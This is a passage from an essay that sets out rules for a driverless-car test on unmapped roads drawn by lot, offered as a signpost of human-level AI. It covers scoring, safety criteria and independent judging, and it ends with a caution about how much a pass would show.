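| Which roads? | All public roads in and around 50 towns, drawn by lot a week ahead, that the company has never mapped. Ten must have snow on the ground. |
| How much human help? | Nobody aboard can drive. The cars may ask for remote help at most ten times in 100,000 miles. |
| How good is human-level? | Driving examiners watch recordings of the cars and of local drivers on the same routes, without knowing which is which, and rate the cars at least as highly. |
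| How safe? | In the company's ordinary service, injury claims per mile are no higher than for human drivers in the same areas. |
| Who decides? | A testing body, named in advance, that has no financial interest in the result. If no company takes part, the result is "unknown". |
| What should follow, and when? | Within five years, AI passes equally strict tests in ten other skilled jobs. If not, the signpost was a false alarm. |
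| What will people do? | A named agency publishes its plan for those ten jobs within 60 days of a hit. |

The idea for the lottery comes from Second Thoughts, which proposed testing a robot by having it do the laundry in a house its makers had never seen. The lottery matters because Waymo could meet most of the other rules by mapping more cities, which would be poor evidence of general ability. Waymo is far from meeting these rules, since its cars in California stop for help about once every 206 miles and need a detailed map of each area.

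The rules determine whether a car has passed the test, but not whether driving in a strange town is good evidence of human-level AI. Anyone who adopts this signpost should therefore also write down, before the test, how likely a car would be to pass if human-level AI were still far away. If that probability is 40 percent, a pass should change few plans.
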